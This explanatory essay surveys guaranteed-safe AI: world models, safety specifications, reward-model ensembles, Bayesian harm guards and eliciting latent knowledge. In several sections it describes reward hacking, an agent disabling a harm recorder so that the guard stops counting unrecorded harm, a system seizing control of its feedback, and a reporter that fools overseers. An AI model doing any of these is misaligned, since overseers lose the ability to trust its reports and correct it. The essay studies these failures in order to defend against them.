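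Much of the published criticism of guaranteed-safe AI concerns the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only around 20% of the risk. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) objects that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

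Nora Ammann, who contributed to the original proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model needs to be sound but not exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature. She applies the same idea to Dickson's argument that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body. She would instead check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it into a cell. She accepts that this would also exclude some helpful gene therapies.

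Worst-case planning is a good answer to the objection that an AI could exploit errors in the world model, at least where the science is solid enough to establish what can't happen. It doesn't help with harms that the specification omits. If the specification only rules out viruses that can enter human cells, a virus that destroys wheat but can't enter human cells would pass, however conservative the model of the proteins.

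Dickson also argues that the specification would be hard to write. Certifying that a DNA sequence is safe would require a full definition of harm, and misinformation is even harder to specify, because a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Ammann replies to this kind of objection that a specification can define the states a system must not enter in one particular setting, without capturing everything people value. She adds that AI tools can search for surprising consequences of a draft rule. Most other approaches to AI safety have the same gap, she argues, and here the rule is at least explicit, so people can inspect it.

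Marking out forbidden states is the most useful of these ideas. "The flask must stay sealed" is easier to write and check than "nobody may inhale fumes", and it excludes both the corridor and the storeroom. It also forbids some harmless deliveries, just as a cautious world model allows for some impossible events. If the specified harm includes every case of intended harm, the bracket in the inequality can't be positive, and intended harm stays within the limit. Caution can therefore protect against a gap if people apply it to the specification, but they have to recognise the hazard first. One of the proposal's examples, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, protects people only from the pathogens its designers listed.

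Ammann also describes a design in which an advanced controller may act only while a simpler backup could still return the system to safety. The verifier then needs to check only a step or two ahead. The design would suit a power grid, where operators know which states they can recover from. In the storeroom, someone may have breathed the fumes before any backup takes over, and engineers who define "safe" by the alarm would see no need for recovery.

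A clever AI system could also hide something harmful inside a solution that passes the check. Ammann suggests demanding a proof that the solution is the only one possible. The system could then only submit that solution or decline, so it would have almost no opportunity to hide anything harmful. For the delivery robot, two plans pass, so the engineers would have to tighten the rule until only one did. The remaining plan would not necessarily be the container. A limit of 0.5% on the alarm rate, for example, would leave only the storeroom.

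Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods, and Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Ammann replies that short guarantees are still useful if a system must get a new one before it continues. That seems right for dangers that appear quickly, but harm that develops slowly could fall outside every period.

Ammann doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She thinks it is more promising for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems. Limiting the approach to these systems avoids some of the hardest cases but doesn't solve them. On the AI Alignment Forum, a reader of Dalrymple and colleagues asked what specification would let someone radically change their ideas without being driven insane, and why we should expect to find one.

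### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme initially aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, explained why the programme had dropped a planned strand of machine-learning research. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. The programme would instead build broader tools for mathematical modelling and proof. As a first demonstration, he favoured a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure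 that communicates over the internet.

Dalrymple also pointed out that a proof checker is harder for AI systems to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A proof covering arbitrary data would have caught the problem with the key-value store. But a proof only establishes the stated property, so the altered IronFleet program passed verification even though it carried out repeated requests twice.

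Ammann had taken over as director by May 2026, when she set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis. ARIA had moved £18 million from machine learning to the tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The thesis also argues that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People don't have to trust the AI system that wrote a proof, because a small, well-tested program can check the proof, but they must trust the rule that the proof is about and the assumptions behind it. In terms of the inequality above, they must trust that the true world is in the model set and that the bracket is small.

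ARIA is funding monitors that would check the world model's assumptions by comparing incoming observations with the model and reporting any mismatch. For the safety specification, it wants tools that help people put unspoken knowledge into words and show them edge cases and counterexamples. It also supports research on how the people affected by a system can agree on acceptable risks.

A tool of this kind could show the storeroom plan next to the sealed container, with the predicted exposure for each (30% and less than 1%), and almost anyone would see the problem. But the tool can show exposure only if the world model predicts it, and the proposal requires a world model to cover only effects relevant to the specification. If the specification is a rule about alarms, a model could meet that requirement and still leave out the fumes.

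## Planning against several specifications at once

Planning for several world models led the delivery robot into the storeroom because the robot applied the same faulty rule to every model. The remedy is to keep a set of specifications as well, and to accept a plan only if it meets all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect adequate rules to be hard to write, so they allow the safety specification to be a single rule, a set of rules or a probability distribution over rules.

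Suppose the engineers aren't sure that the alarm captures what people want, so they add a second rule, "no one is exposed". No plan can guarantee zero exposure, so this rule also allows a 1% risk per delivery.

| World models considered | Rules | Plan chosen | Exposure if M1 is true | Exposure if M2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 only | Alarm | Corridor | 0.5% | 20% |
| M1 only | Alarm and exposure | Corridor | 0.5% | 20% |
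| M1 and M2 | Alarm | Storeroom | 30% | 30% |
| M1 and M2 | Alarm and exposure | Sealed container | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Only the sealed container passes under both world models and both rules. The extra rule lowers the value of the delivery from 9 to 6. As before, a better rule doesn't help a planner that wrongly relies on M1.

### When the guarantee holds

Write S₁, S₂ and so on for the probability of harm under each rule, and L for the limit they share. If a plan π passes every rule in the true world w, the earlier split of the error applies to each rule separately, so

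H(π, w) ≤ L + the smallest of the brackets [H(π, w) − Sᵢ(π, w)].

Unlike adding a world model, adding a rule can shrink the smallest bracket but can never enlarge it. Intended harm stays within the limit if at least one rule counts all the harm the plan would do. It can be a different rule for each plan, and nobody has to know which one. But if every rule misses the harm, the plan still passes. For example, neither rule here mentions skin contact, so a plan that spills the chemical on someone's hand could satisfy both.

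The engineers also can't add every rule they can think of. If one rule forbids moving the flask at all, no delivery can satisfy them all. The robot can rule out a false world model by inspecting the building, but no inspection will show whether people care about a particular rule.

### Treating the written rule as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives its set of candidate rewards from the reward the designer wrote. It treats that reward as evidence about the intended one, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

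"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test map contains only dirt, grass and the target. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and if it takes the reward literally, it may drive through the lava.

Their method estimates which intended rewards could have led Alice to write this one. It assumes that she tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by her real standards, on the test map. If a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each terrain, the probability that w is the intended set of weights is proportional to

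P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of w before seeing Alice's reward, φ counts the features of the robot's behaviour on the test map under that reward, and β measures how good a designer she is. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. No route on the test map crosses lava, so the lava count is always zero and lava's weight affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). This means Alice's reward is no evidence about whether lava is good or bad.

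The robot then samples possible rewards and takes the route with the best worst-case score. In an invented example, the target is worth 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The short route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and the dirt path takes eight.

| Extra value of the lava step | Short route | Dirt path |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −14 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| +20 | 26 | 2 |
| Average score | 6 | 2 |
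| Worst score | −14 | 2 |

Uncertainty alone doesn't protect the robot. If it maximises the average score, it drives into the lava, just as it would if it were sure that lava is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is true in general, because maximising expected reward amounts to planning with one averaged reward.

In a harder version of the test, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each patch of ground. Alice's reward came from 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still avoided lava better than the literal one. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled each patch as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

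As the +20 row shows, this caution makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide when it should ask the designer. The method also can't be expected to work unless the candidates include a reward close to the intended one.

This method might help the delivery engineers if they had tested only in rooms with gas sensors. The alarm rule and the exposure rule would have approved the same plans there, so the robot would treat both as possible and avoid the storeroom. But someone would have to include the exposure rule among the candidates. And if the engineers had tested in the storeroom and kept the alarm rule anyway, the method would count that as evidence that they didn't mind the exposure.

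### All the rewards that agree with a proxy

Candidates can also come from a measure of agreement. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy, which relies on correlation under a base policy, and plan for the worst reward whose correlation with the proxy is r. If we measure rewards in standard deviations from the base policy's average, the worst-case improvement over that policy is

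r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(D − p²)

where p is the new policy's proxy score and D measures how far its behaviour departs from the base policy's. At r = 0.8, a policy with a proxy score of 2 improves the true reward by at least 1.0 if D is 5. If it gets the same score through stranger behaviour, with D at 13, the bound drops to −0.2 and no longer promises any improvement.

The bound requires the true reward to be in the set. It also covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes encounters, because the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be elsewhere.

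Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks such as traffic control and pandemic policy, where it achieved better worst-case scores than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. A variant that assumed the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features did best when the list of features was right, but did worse when the true reward depended on features missing from training. The method also requires choosing r, and the researchers searched over several values for each task, choosing values from 0.3 to 0.9.

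### Ensembles of reward models

In a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers. A network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The chatbot is then trained to get high scores from the reward model, and can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer, so it works as a set of learned specifications.

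Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran an early systematic test. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the people and labelled pairs of answers. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways:

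- the average
- the lowest score, which is worst-case planning
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement

Coste and colleagues note that using the lowest score in the ensemble prevents exploitation as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. The same condition applies to the delivery rules.

They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. The ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% over single reward models with accurate labels, and by up to about 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, averaging still led to worse answers once the search covered enough candidates, but the two cautious rules did not. When they trained the chatbot itself, the cautious rules prevented this decline only when combined with a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty could also prevent it without an ensemble, but it had to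 be 20 times as large and noticeably reduced performance.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human comparisons and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On summaries of Reddit posts, they measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original model. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately.

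The chatbots still produced answers that the ensembles overrated. About 8% of answers in the human data contained lists, but roughly half did after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the ensemble members shared these errors because they all extrapolated in the same wrong direction on answers unlike any in their training data.

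The two studies may differ partly because randomly flipped labels don't consistently favour any style, whereas a learned preference for lists or long summaries affects every comparison in the same way.

### Errors that all the judges share

More recent work explains why adding reward models stops helping. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward on the original model's answers, the gains from training carry over to the true reward. It uses this result to show how averaging several reward models reduces reward hacking. But averaging can't remove an error that all of them share.

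Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a group of judges is worth. If J judges make errors of the same typical size, with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even a thousand judges would be worth only about 1.8.

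They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If five judges all give an answer 8 points, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and all five overrate it by 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so finding the error requires an outside check or further assumptions. Maths problems allow such a check, because the right answer is known. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did. No cleverer way of combining their scores clearly beat the plain average, but only 3% of the available answers were correct, so small differences would have been hard to detect.

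More pessimism doesn't solve the problem. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining scores are limits or approximations of one formula:

combined score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

where r is each member's score and a lower β means more pessimism. If four members give 10 and one gives 0, the result approaches the average of 8 for very large β, is about 5.9 at β = 5, and approaches 0 as β shrinks. If all five give 10, the result is 10 at every β.

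*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model trained against several evaluators at first became more accurate on GSM8K. Later its accuracy fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator.

Another approach penalises unusual answers, whether or not the judges disagree about them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. It predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from the reward. When they picked the best of 512 answers on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 81.1%. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, accuracy was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the combination, and 22.1% when they ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer.

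This can catch an error that every judge shares, provided the answers that exploit it look unusual. Like the lava robot, it also penalises good answers that are unusual. It probably wouldn't catch the storeroom plan if deliveries through storerooms were common. (Pessimism can also be part of the reward model itself. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on such a model did better without the usual drift penalty than with it.)

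### Is a learned specification a model of people?

A reward model is, in a sense, a world model of the people who judge the answers. In the usual version, the probability that someone prefers answer B to answer A depends on the difference between their scores:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A))))

If B scores 2 points more than A, the model predicts that a person will choose B 88% of the time. This is a prediction about the world, so it can be false. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly describes reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model.

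If this is right, the remedies for model exploitation also apply to some specification errors. Engineers can show people the answers that exploit the reward model, record where people's choices differ from the model's predictions, and retrain it, much as the G1's developers ran exploits on the physical robot. Engineers can also treat an ensemble of reward models as a set of possible judges. Planning for the worst case across that set works if it includes an accurate model of the real judges.

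Testing a reward model on new comparisons can also reveal errors, although disagreement among people limits how accurate any model can be. The largest reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles predicted 71.4% of human choices between summaries, and Coste and colleagues report that human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore separates uncertainty about people's preferences from uncertainty in the model itself, and reduces the reward to account for both.

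But the judges can be wrong. Suppose the delivery engineers show people videos and ask whether anyone came to harm. The fumes are invisible, so the judges report harm in only 1% of storeroom deliveries, although 30% expose someone. Write P for the rate of reported harm that the learned specification predicts, J for the rate that the judges would really report, and H for the true rate of intended harm. Then

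H − P = [J − P] + [H − J]

If the specification correctly predicts 1%, the first bracket is zero and the second is 29 points. Only the first bracket is an error in the model of people. Training on more of the same judgements would make the specification reproduce the judges' mistake more reliably.

The substitution test also works here if we replace the model of people with the real judges. If they would reject the plan, the model was wrong, and if they would approve a harmful plan, the specification has a gap. The experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues don't settle which of these problems caused the long summaries, because automated judges evaluated the results. The people in the original data slightly preferred longer summaries, so part of the error may have come from their judgments.

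One response is to model better judges. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a definition of harm could refer to how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. Wise and fully informed judges would object to the storeroom, so if the specification predicted their approval, that would again be a modelling error. But nobody can record the verdict of a hypothetical group, so engineers can no longer compare predicted verdicts directly with real ones, which made such errors easier to fix.

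Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited data on real people usually fits more than one reward function. Someone who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or be afraid of lifts, and a robot helping them in a tall building would need to distinguish the two. They also warn that a system trained on human feedback could maximise its reward by taking control of the feedback. Its predictions about what people will approve could then be perfectly accurate.

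### Specifications that a plan can fully satisfy

The harder a planner searches, the more it can gain from errors in a score. Afrin and Shihab prove that if a search picks the highest-scoring of K answers, and the judges share no fixed offset, the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true quality is at most

√(2v log K)

where v measures the spread of the ensemble's errors. At v = 1, the limit is 2.6 points for 32 answers and 4.3 for 12,500. It grows slowly, but it never stops growing.

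Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded scores from safety specifications to relieve this pressure. A planner could always try to increase a count of people helped, because the count has no upper limit, whereas a plan simply passes or fails a rule that the chance of an alarm must stay below 1%. Suppose that 100 plans pass a rule and one of them exploits a gap to get the highest score. A planner that maximises the score will always choose that plan, but one that checks plans in random order and stops at the first that passes has only a 1% chance of choosing it.

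Limits are also easier to combine than scores, because two limits of 1% can be used together without adjustment. If we add 5 points to every score that one reward model gives for a question, its predictions about people's choices stay the same, but this may change which model gives the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues had to change how they trained their reward models to give them a common zero, because the lowest score would otherwise have been meaningless.

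Even with a bounded safety rule, the delivery robot still maximises speed and convenience. Suppose the engineers bound that goal too, by accepting any plan with a value of at least 6, and the robot picks at random among the plans that qualify. With both world models and only the alarm rule, it is equally likely to choose the storeroom or the container. If the ventilation has failed, the average exposure falls from 30% to 15.4%. Adding the exposure rule reduces it to 0.8%.

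## A guard that learns what counts as harm, and a camera that can be fooled

The delivery engineers had to think of the exposure rule themselves before the robot could use it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guard that learns about harm from data, along with everything else about the world. A separate system, the agent, proposes an action, and the guard blocks it if the estimated chance of harm is above a threshold.

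### Theories that predict both events and harm

The guard uses a collection of theories, each of which assigns a probability to every possible observation and a probability of harm to any action in any situation. The guard starts by giving each theory a weight, called the prior. After every observation, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Each theory's updated weight is called its posterior.

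Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but if the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, the true risk can't exceed it. In practice, some theories fit the data badly, so the guard leaves out those with too little weight.

For the delivery robot, suppose there are four theories, each pairing one of the two ventilation states with one of two interpretations of harm. The weights are invented, and the other figures come from the original example.

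| Theory | Weight | Corridor | Storeroom | Sealed container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation works, an alarm is harm | 93.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Ventilation fails, an alarm is harm | 4.9% | 20% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Ventilation works, exposure is harm | 1.9% | 0.5% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Ventilation fails, exposure is harm | 0.1% | 20% | 30% | 0.8% |
| Weighted average | | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

With a threshold of 1%, a guard that uses the average blocks the corridor but allows the storeroom, because the theories that count exposure have only 2% of the weight. A guard that uses the most pessimistic of the first three theories blocks both and allows the container.

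This qualifies the earlier result that planning for the worst case over many world models can't close a specification gap. That result assumes a fixed specification while the models vary. Here each theory includes its own interpretation of harm, so the specification varies too, and the guard is in effect planning against a set of specifications.

Unlike a fixed list of rules, the set of theories also changes with evidence. If people report harm after a storeroom delivery in which no alarm went off, the two alarm theories are ruled out, because they gave that report a probability of zero. Reports from the corridor can't rule them out, because alarms and exposures occur together there. The developers don't have to write down a rule, but they need a source of data about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of that source to future work.

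### The bound and its conditions

Bengio and colleagues prove two versions of the guarantee. The first assumes the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guard multiplies each theory's posterior by the harm that theory predicts, finds the theory with the highest product, and uses its estimate of the risk. After enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk. By then the true theory has the highest posterior, so any theory with a higher product must predict more harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. It also requires every theory to predict a different pattern of observations, which excludes theories that differ only in what they count as harm.

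The second version drops both assumptions, so the agent's own actions can influence the data. The guard ranks the theories by posterior, highest first. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then blocks an action if the risk exceeds the threshold under any theory it kept.

In the robot's table, α = 1% keeps the first three theories because the third has 1.9%, which is above the required 1% of 99.9%. At α = 3%, the third theory drops out and the storeroom passes.

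Write p for the true theory's prior and δ for the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true risk of harm ≤ highest risk according to any theory in the kept set.

The proof has three steps:

1. Take 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. If the true theory generates the data, this quantity doesn't rise on average.
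2. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ × p is therefore at most δ.
3. Otherwise, the true theory's posterior stays above α, so the guard keeps it. The highest estimate in the kept set is then at least as high as the true theory's own.

With a prior of 10% on the true theory and a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.5%.

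The true theory has to be among the candidates from the start, and it now has to be right about harm as well as physics. Like a set of rules, the guard lets through any harm that none of the candidates includes, however small α is. The proof also assumes exact posteriors, which nobody can compute for a realistic collection of theories. Bengio and colleagues expect the kept set to be much harder to approximate than the posteriors.

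### The exploding bandit

They tested the guards on a bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several levers, or "arms", and receives a reward. Each of the ten arms had a visible list showing which of ten features it had. A hidden list determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of those features it had, with random noise added to each reward.

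If a single reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. Bengio and colleagues set the limit at the average reward expected from the best arm. The agent favoured arms that seemed to give high rewards, which made explosions more likely, much as a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with safety. Episodes also ended after 25 steps or if the guard rejected every arm. The results cover 10,000 episodes.

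| Guard | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true theory (a "cheating" guard, for comparison) | Near zero at low thresholds, frequent at 10% | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Averages over all theories | Zero at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Keeps many theories (α near 0) | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
| Keeps few theories (α near 1) | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths start to reduce it |

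The rule from the first guarantee behaved much like the second rule with α near 0, although the bandit violates that guarantee's assumptions. At intermediate values of α, the second rule performed about as well as averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. So the experiment confirms that α trades safety against reward, but it doesn't show that the cautious rule beats averaging.

A loose threshold is unsafe even under the true theory. If each action had a 10% risk of causing an explosion, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

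The guarantee also requires a very small α, even in this small world. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, each with a prior of about 0.1%, so α must be below about 0.005% to limit the chance of failure to 5%. Guards with a larger α overestimated the risk more often than the theorem promises, but most of these overestimates were for safer arms. When an arm's true risk was 50%, a guard with a large α usually underestimated it.

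All the theories in the bandit experiment use the same definition of harm, a reward above the limit. The experiment therefore tests the guard's caution about how the world works, but not its use of competing interpretations of harm.

### Harm that occurred and harm that someone recorded

A guard that learns about harm has to learn from records. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in when H = 1. The first sets H = 1 when harm has occurred, and the second when the records show that harm has occurred.

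As long as the recorder works, both theories predict the same data, so no observation can favour either of them. If the first theory starts with three times the weight of the second, it still has three times the weight after a million observations.

If the recorder fails, the weights move in the wrong direction. Suppose the agent disables the recorder, someone breathes the fumes, and the log shows no harm. The second theory predicted a clean log, while the first gave it, say, only a 1% chance. The odds in favor of the first theory then fall from 3:1 to 3:100. Another such entry reduces them to 3:10,000, and a guard with α = 1% drops the first theory and no longer counts unrecorded harm. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the data no longer come from the theory it assumes to be true.

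The guard therefore has to stop the first act of tampering. Bengio and colleagues show that as α approaches 0, the probability that the guard keeps both theories as long as the recorder hasn't failed approaches 1. If the first theory treats tampering as harmful, the guard can then block the attempt, and the recorder keeps working until the next one.

The first theory must count the tampering itself as harm. Otherwise the agent could unplug the recorder when the building is empty, and the guard would allow it because nobody gets hurt. The theory must also predict that the proposed action would disable the recorder. A recorder that breaks by accident misleads the guard just as much as one the agent sabotages.

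The drawback of a small α is that it lets in other theories too. If the leading theory has a posterior of 50%, the kept set can contain up to 69 theories at α = 1% and up to 693 at α = 0.1%, and any one of them can be enough to block an action. For example, one theory might be that sealed containers give off a poison that no instrument can detect. It predicts the same records as the sensible theories, so experience never refutes it, and a guard that keeps it will block every delivery in a sealed container. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the guard some evidence about which actions are acceptable.

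### A stolen diamond in a perfect video

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem for a system that plans by predicting video. In its example, an AI guards a diamond by controlling a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the cameras will show. A planner then searches for actions that lead to a video people like.

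One plan might let a thief put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. The predicted video would show the diamond in place, and it would exactly match what the camera records.

To predict that video, the network probably has to represent the photograph somewhere in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second network, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They can train it on situations that people are able to judge. But two very different reporters would give all the right answers in those situations:

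- A direct translator reads off what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe about the diamond.

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the human simulator as a map that translates the observations correctly but uses human-style inference to fill in everything hidden. A search for any map that fits could find this one instead of the direct translation. The two maps disagree only when the video would fool people, and then people can't supply the correct answer for training.

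Penalising the human simulator is difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are more sensitive to the predictor's internal state, since a direct translator should react to hidden facts even when the video stays the same. But a dishonest reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any world that fits the video, and then describe that world. Its answers would vary a great deal without revealing whether the diamond was there.

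The direct translator corresponds to the theory about harm that occurred, and the human simulator to the theory about recorded harm. One advantage of a Bayesian guard is that it doesn't need to determine which theory is right. If it keeps both theories, it blocks the photograph plan as soon as the translator reports a theft.

This could have a severe drawback if the translator is more complicated than the simulator. A common choice of prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the translator needs 20 more bits, it starts with about a millionth of the simulator's weight, and no data will raise that ratio while the cameras work. If the simulator has 50% of the total weight, α would have to be below about one in two million to keep the translator. The kept set could then contain more than a million theories, any one of which could block an action.

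### Which component is at fault?

Even when the video prediction is perfect, whether the fault lies in the world model or the specification depends on what the specification refers to. We can see this by applying the earlier split of the error to the photograph plan, which certainly loses the diamond.

| What the specification forbids | Predicted harm | Specified harm in the true world | Intended harm | Error due to world model | Error due to specification |
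|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A picture without the diamond | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 points | 100 points |
| A vault without the diamond, with a human simulator reporting what is inside | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100 points | 0 points |

In the first row, the plan satisfies the rule in reality as well as in the model, so the specification has a gap. In the second row, the rule is right, but the world model, which here includes the reporter, makes a false prediction about the diamond even though it predicts the video correctly.

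Engineers could also count the reporter as part of the specification, since it classifies predicted states as harmful or harmless. The same network would then produce a specification gap. The choice is partly a matter of convention. More importantly, extra video won't help in either case, because the predictor already gets the video right.

The second row also weakens the earlier rule of thumb that a surprise on camera reveals an error in the world model, because an error about a hidden diamond produces no such surprise. To find the error, someone has to open the vault and look, and they may also need a jeweller if the thief left a good glass copy.

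### When the thing people care about isn't in the model

Opening the vault settles whether the diamond is there because everyone agrees what a diamond is. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that what people value is often harder to define and check. It depends on variables in their own picture of the world, most of which they infer rather than observe.

Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks it as highly as a peaceful one. In another world, the news pictures show mass graves, and the person ranks it low. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news. It has learned how people judge worlds from pictures, but people care about what really happens in them.

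Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead doesn't solve this. They would have to predict the consequences themselves, and they may lack the concepts to understand some of the actions. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which premodern thinkers might have had no way to describe. Watching what people do isn't enough either. Someone can care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect, so those choices contain no information about that concern.

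So far this resembles the gap between harm that occurred and harm that was recorded. But Wentworth adds a harder case, in which there is no fact to compare with the record. Someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, not just want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world satisfies or violates that wish. An AI that adopts the person's model of the world will make bad predictions, and an AI that uses a better model has no variable for ghosts.

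Wentworth calls matching the variables the "pointers problem". He expects many everyday concepts to have a match. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs across the world and helps with prediction, so even an alien's model would probably include them.

The delivery robot could run into a milder version of this problem. Suppose people want nobody to breathe "fumes", which they think of as something you can smell. The robot's model tracks the concentrations of 40 compounds, including an odourless breakdown product that none of these people has heard of. If it is poisonous, they would presumably want to count it as a fume, because poisoning is why they worry about fumes. If it only causes a mild headache, they might disagree about whether to count it, and measuring the air more precisely wouldn't settle that.

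An advanced language model may well understand what people mean by most ordinary words. For "fumes", that includes what they would say if they knew more chemistry. But the engineers still have to make the guard act on that meaning rather than on a substitute that fits the same training answers.

The guard's theorem assumes that one of the theories is true. If people haven't decided whether a mild headache counts as harm, no theory of harm is true yet, and the bound has nothing to refer to. The guard can still keep both readings and block whatever either forbids. This policy is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't justify it. The substitution test has the same limit, since it depends on whether a plan would break the rule in the true world, and here the rule doesn't settle that.

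### LawZero's honest predictor

Bengio now helps lead LawZero, a nonprofit that develops a system called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's central part, a predictor that estimates how likely a statement in ordinary language is to be true, given its training data. Designers would describe a harmful event in words, and the predictor would estimate the chance that an action leads to it.

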